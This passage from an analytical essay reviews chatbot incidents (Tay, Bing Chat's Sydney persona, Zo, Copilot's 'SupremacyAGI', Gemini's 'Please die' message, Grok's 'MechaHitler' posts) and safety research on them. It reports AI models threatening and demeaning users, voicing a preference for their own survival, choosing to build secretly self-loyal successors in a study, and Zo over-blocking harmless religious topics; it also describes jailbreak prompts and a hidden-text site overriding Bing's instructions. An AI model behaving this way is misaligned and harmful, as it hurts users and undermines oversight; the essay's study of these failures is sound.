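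The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 dilemmas with two options each. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations from about two thirds of the dilemmas. Tice and colleagues left the rest out of the documents to see whether any effect would extend to them.

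| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI made the model choose better, which is direct evidence that what people write about AI influences how a model behaves as an AI. The evidence that adding hostile text makes a model choose worse is much weaker. Bad choices rose by six percentage points, and the increase disappeared on questions that the new documents did not cover.

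The figures near 50 per cent are hard to interpret, because a model that picked at random would also score about 50. A small model that chooses the bad option 45 per cent of the time may slightly favour the good one, or it may often fail to understand the question. The figure doesn't show that the model is inclined to misbehave in nearly half of all cases. The low figures are more informative, because a model can't get down to 6 per cent by guessing.

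The results changed again after Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same fine-tuning on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the model trained on ordinary text made misaligned choices 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra stories of bad AI also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because further training can more easily suppress a behavior that the model has already learned to recognize. The harm outlasted the later training only when the researchers added the documents about bad AI near the end of pretraining.

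In this experiment, the later training mostly made badly behaved models behave better, whereas in the 2022 Anthropic paper, RLHF made some worrying answers more common. The questions differed, and this experiment did not use RLHF, so neither result refutes the other. But the older paper does not show that training after pretraining generally makes such answers more common.

Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. The group could not afford to repeat the runs, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary by chance. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment yet. Work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes, provides some related support. They found emergent misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. Training the model on documents that broke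 the association between such cheating and bad character eliminated the wider misbehavior. Here too, what a model had read about a kind of conduct affected how it generalized from that conduct.

For Bing Chat, this evidence is most relevant to the remark about preferring its own survival and to the wishes for power that Roose asked it to express, which resemble the choices in the dilemmas. It is less relevant to the chatbot's quarrels with users. When it told a man looking for a film that he had not been a good user, it sounded more like an offended person than a rogue computer, and the experiments did not remove text about offended people from the training data. GPT-4 was also far more capable than the models in these experiments, and the effect might be larger or smaller in a model of its size.

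### Did Sydney enter later models?

In February 2023, Gwern predicted that Sydney would reappear in any future model trained on internet text, because every article and screenshot about the chatbot would become training material. Some evidence supports his prediction, but most of it is anecdotal.

On 2 August 2024, a Twitter user showed that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 could imitate Sydney in a rant about Kevin Roose. Roose's New York Times article *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024) describes what is apparently the same output. Somebody had asked the model how it felt about him "these days", and it answered with several paragraphs ending, "I hate Kevin Roose." Readers had been sending Roose screenshots of oddly hostile replies about him for months. He concluded that the systems had learned to connect his name with the end of a famous chatbot and "saw me as a threat".

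The connection is plausible, but calling the answer a threat is an interpretation. The phrase "these days" implies that the speaker has some history with Roose. Sydney is the best-known AI with such a history, so a model is likely to continue with a bitter answer. The screenshots came from readers who had noticed something odd, and nobody counted the ordinary replies.

Bjarnason, in *Web dev at the end of the world, from Hveragerði, Iceland*, mocked the idea that the model held a grudge against Roose. He thought the rant meant only that "I hate that guy" is the most common response online to Roose's name. He is probably right that there was no grudge, but his explanation is too simple. Most web pages that mention Roose are presumably ordinary journalism, so a model that repeated the most common response would produce something blander. The question seems to have led the model to answer as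 a particular speaker. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech made the underlying point more carefully when he told Roose that text a chatbot memorizes is "memorialized in the language model".

The most systematic evidence comes from Milička and Bednářová, who had 12 models write fables for children about two animals, most of them with a hidden meaning about humans, AI or both. Each model wrote some fables with no system prompt, some with the leaked instructions for Bing Chat, and some with only the words "You are Sydney". In the last case, anything specific to Sydney has to come from training. With 21 pairs of animals and six topics, this produced 4,536 texts, including some refusals.

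The researchers found that models given only the name Sydney wrote fables with one of the original chatbot's habits, the repetition of nearly identical phrases. In their example, by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a turtle and a hedgehog confess their weaknesses to each other in strings of short parallel sentences. This is suggestive at best, because fairy tales are full of repetition and the paper does not compare how often the habit appears with and without the name. It also does not measure whether the Sydney fables are more hostile to humans. The texts are public, so others could check.

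Models reacted differently to the leaked instructions. Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of 126 requests when given the instructions, but played Sydney freely when given only the name. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote that it was Claude, not Sydney, and then told the story. Milička and Bednářová also state that the instructions do not recreate the original character even on the public versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If so, the instructions alone can't have produced Sydney, and the particular training of the February model must have mattered.

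Reports about Sydney have spread into training text, which makes the other experiments harder to interpret. GPT-4o, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 all came out after February 2023, and their makers very probably trained them on some of these reports. When one of these models leaves its role and talks about its hidden feelings, or about AI ruling people, it may be drawing partly on reports of Bing Chat. To rule that out, researchers would have to repeat the tests on models whose training text ends before the episode.

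## What did companies change in their products, and did the outbursts stop?

Microsoft had only days to respond to the outbursts from Tay and Bing Chat, and retraining a model takes weeks or months. It therefore first changed the controls around the chatbots, for example by blocking topics and shortening conversations. The quickest measure for Tay was to switch it off.

### Zo and the blocked topics

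Microsoft released Zo, Tay's successor, on Kik in December 2016 and later on other services. It built Zo to avoid the kinds of subject that had got Tay into trouble. Zo refused to continue if a user mentioned the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, even in a friendly remark, but it would discuss Christianity. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin called Zo "politically correct to the worst possible extreme" in a 2018 Quartz article about this behavior.

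Such a block would have stopped Tay's denial of the Holocaust, but it treats a Jewish user who mentions the Torah like a troll. It also misses offensive answers to harmless questions. In July 2017, during a conversation about health care, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Qur'an was violent. Stuart-Ulin tested Zo a year later, so Microsoft may have tightened the block in between.

Microsoft closed Zo in stages during 2019. The bot had run for more than two years without a scandal on Tay's scale, so the blocks may have worked roughly as the company intended. Launching the bot on a private messaging service instead of Twitter probably helped too.

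### Did Tay lead to Microsoft's responsible-AI organization?

In February 2023, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called Tay a catalyzing event for the company, Mollman reports. He said Microsoft was convinced of AI's importance and had to solve such problems to avoid similar mistakes. Sarah Bird called Tay "a very important learning experience in the company" in CTech's *Bird’s eye view*, an interview from August 2023. CTech's reporter, not Bird, states that Microsoft established its responsible-AI department as a result of Tay.

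The founding dates fit this story but don't prove it. CTech dates FATE, a research group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, to 2016 but doesn't give a month, so the group may predate Tay's release that March. In about 2017, Microsoft set up Aether, a committee that advises its leaders on AI ethics. The Responsible AI Standard, a set of rules for product teams, followed in 2019, three years after Tay.

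Other events also shaped the Standard. Bird explained its first fairness goal, that a system should work equally well for different groups, using the example of Gender Shades, a 2018 study that found commercial face-analysis software made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. Bird also worked at Facebook for part of the time between Tay and the Standard, and Scott joined Microsoft after Tay, so both were relying partly on what colleagues had told them. Tay was probably one of several causes, and it may have made the work easier to fund.

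Bird said the first version of the Standard was "not very actionable" because it told teams to make a system fair without explaining how.

If Tay did influence Microsoft, the effect should be visible in what the company checked before releasing Bing Chat. Aether reviewed an early GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. Hanna Wallach recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that the review had found risks such as stereotyping, invented facts and highly persuasive language. Her list includes demeaning groups, which was Tay's main fault, but not hostility towards the user. Bing Chat then demeaned groups relatively little but showed a good deal of hostility towards users. This fits the idea that Microsoft had prepared for another Tay, though a team of fairness researchers would have looked for stereotypes anyway.

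### Five turns at a time

In December 2016, Microsoft publicized a conversation with Zo that lasted 1,229 turns and almost ten hours. On 17 February 2023, three days after Roose's conversation with Bing Chat, Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic by clicking a broom icon, which cleared the context.

Microsoft announced the cap in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1 per cent figure makes the cap sound milder than it was. Five turns come to only ten messages, so the cap also cut off conversations that would have run to between 10 and 50 messages.

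The cap addressed both causes Microsoft had named, since it ruled out long sessions and gave an angry user little time to set the tone. Clearing the context also removes any hostile line the model would otherwise continue from. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* noted that many tricks for getting past the safeguards also took a series of prompts, which is hard to fit into five. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, conceded on Twitter that the cap was "Not the best way—just the fastest."

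Microsoft soon began to relax its limit on chat turns. The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* (2023) reported the first increase, to six turns. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reported the next increases, and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reported the last. The right-hand column of the table shows which of February's outbursts came early enough in a conversation to fit within each limit.

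| From (2023) | Turns per session | Turns per day | Outbursts that would have fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Von Hagen (one message), perhaps O'Brien (a handful) |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | The same |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | The same |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Also the Reddit user (about eight messages) |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 | Also outbursts after 15 questions, Microsoft's danger point |
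| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Also outbursts at twice that length |

The cap could not have prevented the threat to von Hagen, and within three weeks it was loose enough to allow another quarrel like the one over the Avatar film. Yet no wave of threats like February's seems to have followed. So by spring something other than the cap was probably preventing such outbursts, although fewer journalists were trying to provoke the chatbot by then.

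### Who said what

One change that may have helped is the tagging system that Parakhin announced on 24 February. It addressed the cause he had proposed, that the model lost track of who was speaking. According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, the model had sometimes failed to tell apart its own answers, users' questions and search results.

If the model could not tell a search result from its own earlier words, an article quoting Sydney's threats could have had the same effect as a threat it had already made in that conversation. Better tags would then have reduced two of the suspected causes, the confusion between speakers and the influence of hostile press coverage. Microsoft has not published a test of this.

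Parakhin said a new version of the hidden instructions, "Prompt v96", required the tags. That version would change the tone of voice and relax some constraints, and it was needed before conversations could be made longer.

Users also extracted parts of the revised instructions, which required the chatbot to end the conversation when it disagreed with the user and to "refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience". Nearly the same rules appeared in a prompt that a user extracted from GitHub Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant for programmers. A programmer is unlikely to ask a coding tool about its existence, so Microsoft probably copied the rules from one product to another.

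A rule that the chatbot must end the conversation when there is a disagreement stops arguments from escalating, whatever the cause, but it doesn't correct the chatbot's mistakes. Under the new rule, the man who wanted to see Avatar would have avoided the insults, but the chatbot could still have insisted that it was 2022 and then ended the conversation.

### No feelings, please

Microsoft also stopped the chatbot from talking about itself. In a Bloomberg story that The Star ran, a reporter thanked Bing for being so cheerful. Bing suggested several follow-up questions, including "How do you feel about being a search engine?" When she clicked it, Bing replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. She asked whether she had said something wrong and got several blank responses. In another exchange, she asked whether she could call it Sydney as a pretend name, and it answered, "This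 conversation is over. Goodbye."

The software that suggested questions evidently didn't account for the rule that ended conversations. Like Zo's blocked topics, the rule was triggered by a subject rather than by hostility. It addressed the touchy persona, which would have had difficulty pleading for its life or confessing its love without mentioning feelings. The rule would have cut off most of Roose's conversation and the later part of Roach's, but it might not have stopped a quarrel about a date, which need not involve any mention of feelings.

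At the start of March, Microsoft also gave users some control over Bing's persona by introducing three tones: "Precise" for shorter answers focused on search, "Creative" for longer and more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" in between. Microsoft had first considered such a switch in its post about the first week, as a way to trade precision against creativity in search answers. The switch also fit Parakhin's complaint that his team could make Bing interesting or well grounded, but not easily both. Users could still choose the livelier character. Parakhin said the switch also selected between differently trained models, so the change was partly to the model itself.

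In the same release notes, Microsoft wrote that it had improved behaviors that unnecessarily constrained the chatbot's replies or made them seem "defensive or adversarial". So it was fixing some of the restrictions' side effects within two weeks of adding them.

Users had complained about those side effects from the start. Windows Latest (2023) found Bing "very dumbed down" and reported that it would no longer create questionnaires, a task unrelated to threats. TechRadar made the same complaint in an article titled *Microsoft’s tinkering with ChatGPT-powered Bing is doing more harm than good*. Others missed the chatbot's personality. Peter Yang, a product manager at the games company Roblox, remarked that the AI was meant to provide answers but that people just wanted to "feel connection". When Parakhin asked his followers whether to raise the limits, 94 per cent of the 64 respondents wanted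 more than the modest increase he had offered.

The poll drew on people who followed a Bing executive on Twitter, so it is weak evidence about ordinary users. But the complaint about questionnaires reflects a real drawback, since users who had never seen a threat lost a useful function for no noticeable benefit.

### Copilot demands worship

A year after Sydney, users again posted threats from the same product, which Microsoft had by then renamed Copilot. In late February 2024, they shared a prompt that treated the chatbot as "SupremacyAGI", an AI that people had to worship. The chatbot told one user who refused that it could hunt them down with drones, robots and cyborgs, according to The Daily Dot's *‘I can unleash my army of cyborgs’*. It told another user, "I am your superior and your master," in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meet Microsoft Copilot's "evil twin," SupremacyAGI*.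 The punishments it listed for disobedience included prison and an implanted chip to control the user's thoughts.

Unlike Bing Chat's threats in 2023, these replies are fully AI-supremacist. They are also about as heavily prompted as such statements can be, since the user supplied the name and the idea of worship, and the model added the cyborgs. One person who reproduced them said it had taken a few tries. Microsoft called the behavior "an exploit, not a feature", which seems fair for these replies.

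The company gave much the same explanation for two other cases, though it fits them less well. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes a user who told Copilot that emojis caused them extreme pain because of post-traumatic stress disorder. Copilot used one anyway and apologized for the accident. It then used emojis three more times and wrote, "I don't care if you live or die."

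The way a language model continues text may explain this without any malice. If Copilot's training or instructions made emojis very likely, one could slip in despite the request. The conversation then contained a speaker who had hurt somebody right after being asked not to, and the next text could either apologize or present the harm as intended. Copilot apologized at first, but after more emojis had made an accident less believable, it wrote as if it had meant the harm. Asking a chatbot to leave out emojis is not an attack on its safeguards, even though the request was odd and the user may well have been testing it.

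In the other case, Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked Copilot whether he should end his life. It first told him that he had a lot to live for, then reversed itself, suggested that he might not deserve happiness and ended with a devil emoji. Microsoft said such replies came from prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems" and that people using the service as intended would not see them. Fraser denied having done anything "particularly sneaky or tricky". Even if he was testing the system, people in distress do ask chatbots this question, so it is hard to call it unintended use.

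In March 2024, Microsoft announced "prompt shields", filters that look for manipulative prompts and block them before they reach the model. According to ITPro Today's *Microsoft Creates Tools to Stop Users From Tricking Chatbots* (2024), the company offered them to developers who build their own assistants on its platform. Bird named repeated questions and role-playing prompts as signs of an attack. Such a filter might well catch the SupremacyAGI prompt, but Fraser's question, as Davalos and Bass report it, has neither sign. Bird called these tricks "an inherent weakness of the model technology" and said that "you can't rely on the model alone".

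### Gemini's message to a student

In November 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini sent a threatening message to a user who does not appear to have sought it. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the problems of aging adults, and told CBS News he had been asking how to prevent elder abuse. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Gemini then addressed him as "human", called him a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ended, "Please die. Please."

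The message threatens no action. It is aimed at "you and only you", so it is not a claim that AI should dispose of people in general. It most resembles Bing Chat's "irrelevant and doomed", but it is crueler. Reddy was scared for more than a day, and he and his sister worried about how it might affect someone who was alone and already thinking of self-harm.

Some people on Reddit suspected that Reddy had manipulated the chatbot, which he denied. His sister had posted a working link to the conversation, so the evidence includes more than a screenshot. Google did not answer CBS News' specific questions about manipulation. It called the reply "non-sensical", although the message was fluent and its meaning was clear, and said it had acted to prevent similar outputs.

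Google also told Information Age that the incident appeared to be isolated and that it was working to stop people from sharing or continuing the conversation. Others had apparently continued it by then. PPC Land describes screenshots in which a user answered that they didn't want to die, and Gemini drafted a reply that repeated the demand. A hostile reply is to be expected once a hostile message is in the context, so this one does not explain the first. To explain the first, somebody would have to rerun the conversation from just before that message a few hundred times and count the hostile replies. Closing the conversation protected users but made that test harder for anyone outside Google.

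### Sixteen hours of Grok

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X (formerly Twitter). Like Tay's posts, these were mostly abuse of human groups, not claims about machines.

xAI apologized on X four days later. It blamed an update to the software around the model, which it said had been active for 16 hours, about as long as Tay's first run. The update had brought back old instructions that made Grok too responsive to other users' posts, including extremist ones. The company said it had found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human", in an engaging way.

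This makes Grok more like Bing Chat than Tay in one respect. xAI instructed Grok to mirror the user's tone, which Microsoft had listed as a fault in its own chatbot in 2023. Microsoft had also used hidden instructions to tell Bing Chat to give "engaging" responses. Like Tay, Grok answered strangers in public on a site full of people who wanted to see it misbehave. But Grok composed its own posts, while many of Tay's worst posts repeated a user's words on command.

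xAI explained much more than Microsoft did in 2016, when Peter Lee mentioned a vulnerability without describing it. The explanation is plausible, since removing the lines is a simple test that the company could run. Its statement that the cause was independent of the underlying language model is harder to accept. An instruction to be blunt and match the tone of a thread can only produce praise of Hitler from a model that is willing to write it. xAI did not show that another company's model would have reacted in the same way.

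### Gone, or harder to reach?

Later incidents don't by themselves show that the measures failed. Suppose a company cuts the share of hostile conversations from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 while its traffic grows from one million conversations to 100 million. It would still have 1,000 hostile conversations, so the press would have as many examples to report as before, even though each conversation was a hundred times less likely to turn hostile. Microsoft and Google have not published their actual rates, and the 2026 test by Guey and colleagues doesn't provide them either.

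The evidence on Microsoft's chatbot is better, because people kept finding ways around the restrictions. In 2023 Cristiano Giardina made a website called "Bring Sydney Back", which used text invisible to human readers to override Bing Chat's hidden instructions and bring back the Sydney persona. Overriding the instructions would not have brought Sydney back so easily if the measures had removed it from the model.

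In 2024, a user quoted by Windows Central similarly noticed that Copilot ended the conversation when people resisted SupremacyAGI too openly. The rule about disagreement, or something like it, was apparently still in effect a year later. It protected users who argued but let SupremacyAGI keep giving orders to those who played along.

Microsoft's changes seem to have made hostile replies much rarer for users who weren't looking for them, while leaving it possible to elicit them on purpose. Fraser's exchange is a possible exception. Gemini's message shows that another company's chatbot could still produce an unprovoked outburst nearly two years after Bing Chat made the problem famous.

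On 6 August 2024, Microsoft removed the option to switch between tones. Until then, users could reportedly still reach a version of Sydney's original model by choosing "Creative".

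## How much did the episodes shape later safety training?

Most of Microsoft's changes to Bing Chat after February 2023 worked around the model: shorter sessions, forbidden subjects, new hidden instructions. It is harder to tell whether Tay, GPT-3 and Sydney changed how companies train the models themselves, because a company can revise its training data without telling anyone. Evidence of influence comes in three strengths:

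- Stated reason: the developers write that they did the work because of the episode.
- Cited example: they mention the episode to illustrate a problem, but have other reasons for working on it.
- Timing only: the change came after the episode, and the developers gave other reasons or none.

These grades are rough. Researchers like to open papers with a famous disaster, so they may cite an episode partly for effect. But OpenAI had a commercial reason not to name its partner's product, so some influence may never have been acknowledged in print.

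### Tay becomes the standard example

Tay's clearest influence was on research into offensive chatbots. In the survey of earlier work in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook wrote that any chatbot open to the public has to withstand deliberate attacks, and gave Tay as the example. But their main reason for the project was that a model trained on human conversations also learns the offensive parts, which would have been a problem even without Tay.

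Xu and colleagues' central idea was to pay people to provoke chatbots, roughly as 4chan's users had done. Crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with chatbots, tried to goad them into offensive replies, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. This produced 5,784 conversations. About 40 percent of the messages were offensive, and a third of those came from the chatbots. The researchers used the data to train a classifier, a program that sorted messages into safe and unsafe. When it flagged a message from either side, the chatbot gave a canned reply or changed the subject.

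They also tried to build safety into the model itself, so that it wouldn't depend on a filter someone could remove. Wherever the classifier found something offensive in the training conversations, they replaced the next reply with a change of subject. In one example, somebody calls a person ugly, and the model learns to suggest talking about paddleboarding.

Deleting the offensive conversations would have been simpler, but a model trained without insults does not learn how to answer them, and the group's models often copied what users wrote. People also provoke chatbots often. Xu and colleagues cite a study that found almost 30 times as much profanity in people's conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot as in their conversations with each other.

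In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) named a category of failure after Tay. In the "Instigator (Tay) effect", a system produces harmful content itself. In the "Yea-Sayer (ELIZA) effect", named after an early chatbot that turned users' statements back on them, a system goes along with something harmful that a user has written. Their example is Tay's successor, Zo, which answered "Heck women:(" when told that women exaggerate their problems at work. In the "Impostor effect", a system gives bad advice when someone's safety is at stake.

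The label fits Tay only partly. Many of its worst posts repeated a user's words, and Dinan and colleagues discuss parroting under ELIZA.

They contributed a framework for deciding whether to release a model, along with some quick safety tests. They did not offer a new way to train chatbots, and wrote that they would "not fix the underlying problems with the data or the model". They also reviewed an earlier finding, which now looks relevant to Bing Chat, that chatbots trained on clean conversations sometimes "react with counter-aggression" when users abuse them. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) repeats the three categories, again with Tay as the best-known case, and notes that the categories had already inspired further work. Tay had given researchers an example to cite and a shared name for a problem.

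The best example of researchers giving one of these episodes as a reason for their safety work comes from DeepMind. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) opens with Peter Lee's admission that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight" with Tay. Perez, Huang and colleagues argue that such oversights happen because people can write only so many tests by hand, and they present their method as a way to reduce the number of oversights.

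In that method, one language model writes questions, the chatbot under test answers them, and a classifier picks out the offensive answers. Of half a million questions, 3.7 percent drew offensive replies, which gave the researchers 18,444 failures without a manual search. After reinforcement learning, the question-writing model drew offensive replies more than 40 percent of the time, but most of its questions were similar. The word "invisible" appeared in 78 percent of them, as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

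This experiment probably would not have caught Tay's best-known weakness, obeying the command "repeat after me", because the researchers discarded any test message without a question mark. They could have asked their model to write commands as well, but only if someone had thought to do so.

The machine-written questions were also milder than those people write, so Perez and colleagues regarded human and automatic testing as complementary. Only 2.3 percent of the simplest set were offensive in themselves, compared with 36 percent of the questions from Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers. Parakhin later made a similar complaint about the model Microsoft had set to attack itself. Perez and colleagues also generated whole conversations and found that one offensive reply tended to lead to more. They advised ending such conversations as early as possible, a year before Microsoft limited Bing Chat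 conversations to five turns.

Some of this work influenced later systems. DeepMind trained its classifier on the Facebook conversations. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes one of its training techniques as related to work by Perez and colleagues, very probably this paper. Research that cites Tay is therefore connected, though weakly, to the training of GPT-4. I don't put much weight on this connection, because by 2022 language models were producing enough offensive text of their own to justify the same research.

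### GPT-3 and the three steps of InstructGPT

OpenAI's main response to GPT-3's faults was InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three training steps.

The researchers began by having about 40 contractors write good answers to prompts. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts.

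The second step used comparisons. A contractor received between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. The researchers used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. For each pair, the training tries to make this quantity small:

−log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

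Here r_better and r_worse are the two scores, and σ converts the gap between them into the probability that a contractor prefers the better answer. If the better answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If the reward model instead scores the worse answer 2 points higher, the penalty is 2.13, and the training corrects the scores more strongly.

In the third step, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. Leaving out some refinements, it maximized

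score − β · log(p_new / p_old),

where p_new is the probability the model now gives an answer, p_old is the probability it gave that answer before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely costs 2.3β. The penalty discourages the model from chasing strange answers that happen to fool the reward model. It also keeps the model close to where it started, which may be one reason RLHF leaves so much of a model's earlier repertoire within reach.

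Ouyang and colleagues wanted to stop GPT-3 from making up facts, producing biased or toxic text and ignoring instructions. They did not list talk of AI takeover among the faults to fix. Contractors also recorded whether an answer contained violence, denigrated a protected group or was unsuitable for a customer assistant. Their paper mentions superhuman AI as background, because RLHF is part of several proposals for controlling systems more capable than people. That concern is about future systems and doesn't depend on anything GPT-3 wrote about ruling the world.

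RLHF is also older than the Guardian essay of September 2020. Researchers developed it for simulated robots and Atari games in work published in 2017 and had applied it to language models by 2019. GPT-3's passage about destroying humankind in that essay therefore gets the weakest grade, timing only.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, a large improvement by the project's own standard. But the training would probably not have prevented another essay like the Guardian's. InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when the result could be harmful, and when told to write something toxic, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

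The extra training also took little computing, with the first and third steps together using less than 2 percent as much as GPT-3's pretraining. If the ratio was similar for GPT-4, the amount of computing required is a poor explanation for Bing Chat's apparent shortage of RLHF. Collecting human judgments takes time, however, and OpenAI reportedly told Microsoft it needed time.

### The rules were there before Sydney

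In September 2022, five months before Bing Chat's release, DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot that, like Bing Chat, could search the web. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, gave it 23 rules. They showed each tester one rule and asked them to get Sparrow to break it in conversation. They trained a reward model on the results to predict violations, then used reinforcement learning to train Sparrow to avoid them while still giving answers that people preferred.

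Several of the rules read like a list of complaints about Bing Chat.

| Sparrow's rule, September 2022 | What Bing Chat did |
|---|---|
| No threats | Threatened Lazar with blackmail and ruin |
| No insults to the user or anyone else | Compared O'Brien to Hitler |
| No claims to have feelings or opinions | Told Roose that some requests made it "sad and angry" |
| No relationship with the user | Declared its love for Roose |
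| No claims to have acted in the real world | Claimed to have controlled developers' webcams |
| Nothing obviously false | Insisted in February 2023 that it was still 2022 |
| No unnecessary repetition | Repeated nearly identical phrases |

Researchers evidently knew these were faults without Sydney's example. For their rules about harm, Glaese and colleagues looked for possible failures in published research rather than relying on another accident, because their starting model rarely wrote anything harmful unless a user provoked it. For the rule against endorsing conspiracy theories, they cite McGuffie and Newhouse's study of GPT-3 and extremist text. This is a small documented influence of GPT-3's outputs on safety training, unrelated to the Guardian essay.

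Sparrow still broke the rule in 8 percent of conversations in which people tried to make it do so. Glaese and colleagues wrote that their list of rules needed substantial expansion before anyone used it in a real product.

Anthropic had also been working on such problems. In 2022 it used RLHF to train a "helpful and harmless" assistant. According to Glaese and colleagues, crowdworkers picked the best reply at each turn when they were looking for help and the worst when they were trying to provoke the assistant. With *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic released 38,961 recorded attacks on its models. The models trained with RLHF became harder to attack successfully as they grew, up to 52 billion parameters, while the other types showed no such trend.

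That December, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaces human judgments about harm with a model's judgments, guided by a short list of written principles called the constitution. One model writes two replies to a prompt, and another picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a preference model, which has the same role as InstructGPT's reward model. Anthropic wanted to supervise AI systems with less human labor and to make the principles easier to inspect. It also wanted to fix a problem with its earlier harmless assistant, which had become evasive.

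All of this work predates the outbursts of February 2023, so they can't have caused it. Companies may still have learned something from Bing Chat about releasing a model before its training is finished. That lesson would be more for managers than for researchers, and would be unlikely to appear in a paper on training methods.

### What OpenAI published afterwards

On 16 February 2023, OpenAI published a long post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). According to Willison's timeline, Roose's article on Bing Chat appeared the same day. The post mentions neither Bing nor Sydney, and OpenAI had probably prepared most of it before the scandal. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT users had shared outputs they considered politically biased, offensive or otherwise objectionable. It promised clearer guidelines for the people who rate answers, more room for users to customize the chatbot,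 and public input on its rules.

The episodes could have influenced training without leaving a public record. OpenAI explained in the post that it met its reviewers weekly as part of an "ongoing relationship", so after the reports about Bing Chat, it could have told them within days to mark down hostile replies.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Sydney was not the origin of its safety work, because OpenAI wrote in the system card, a document on the model's risks, that it had been preparing the release since early August 2022. Sydney could have influenced only the last few weeks of that preparation. OpenAI also wrote in the system card that it had "applied lessons from earlier deployments", which might include Bing Chat. OpenAI's product page *GPT-4* mentions lessons from "our previous models", which more naturally refers to GPT-3 and the models behind ChatGPT, since Bing Chat ran on an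 early GPT-4.

The methods in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* deal mostly with faults other than threats and claims of superiority. One method uses GPT-4 itself to classify replies during RLHF as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe answer. The training then rewards the category that suits the request. The published examples concern bombs, dangerous chemicals and cheap cigarettes. An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to buy the cigarettes, and the later one answered. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5.

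These examples and the 82 percent figure concern how the model handles a user's request, but Bing Chat's worst fault was how it treated the user. The Reddit user who wanted to see Avatar had made an acceptable request, so a better policy on refusals would not have helped him. OpenAI could have used the same kind of judge against hostility, and perhaps it did. More than 50 outside experts also tested the model, partly for risks such as power seeking, but the report presents that as preparation for very advanced AI. In this evidence, only the timing suggests that Sydney influenced GPT-4.

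The acknowledgments of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) thank "the Microsoft Bing team and Microsoft's safety teams for their partnership on safe deployment". The companies were evidently working together on safety and may well have discussed what went wrong in 2023, but the acknowledgment doesn't establish that they did, or that any such discussion changed later safety training.

In 2024, OpenAI also published its Model Spec, a set of guidelines for how its models should behave, and asked the public for comments. This followed a plan for public input that OpenAI had announced on the day of Roose's article, in a post about complaints over ChatGPT. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts the Model Spec with Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI relied on human feedback to apply its guidelines, while Anthropic had a model interpret the principles.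 One principle quoted in the article is that the model should not choose toxic, racist or sexist responses. That rule would have covered Tay's abuse, but it is so obvious that nobody would have needed Tay's example to write it.

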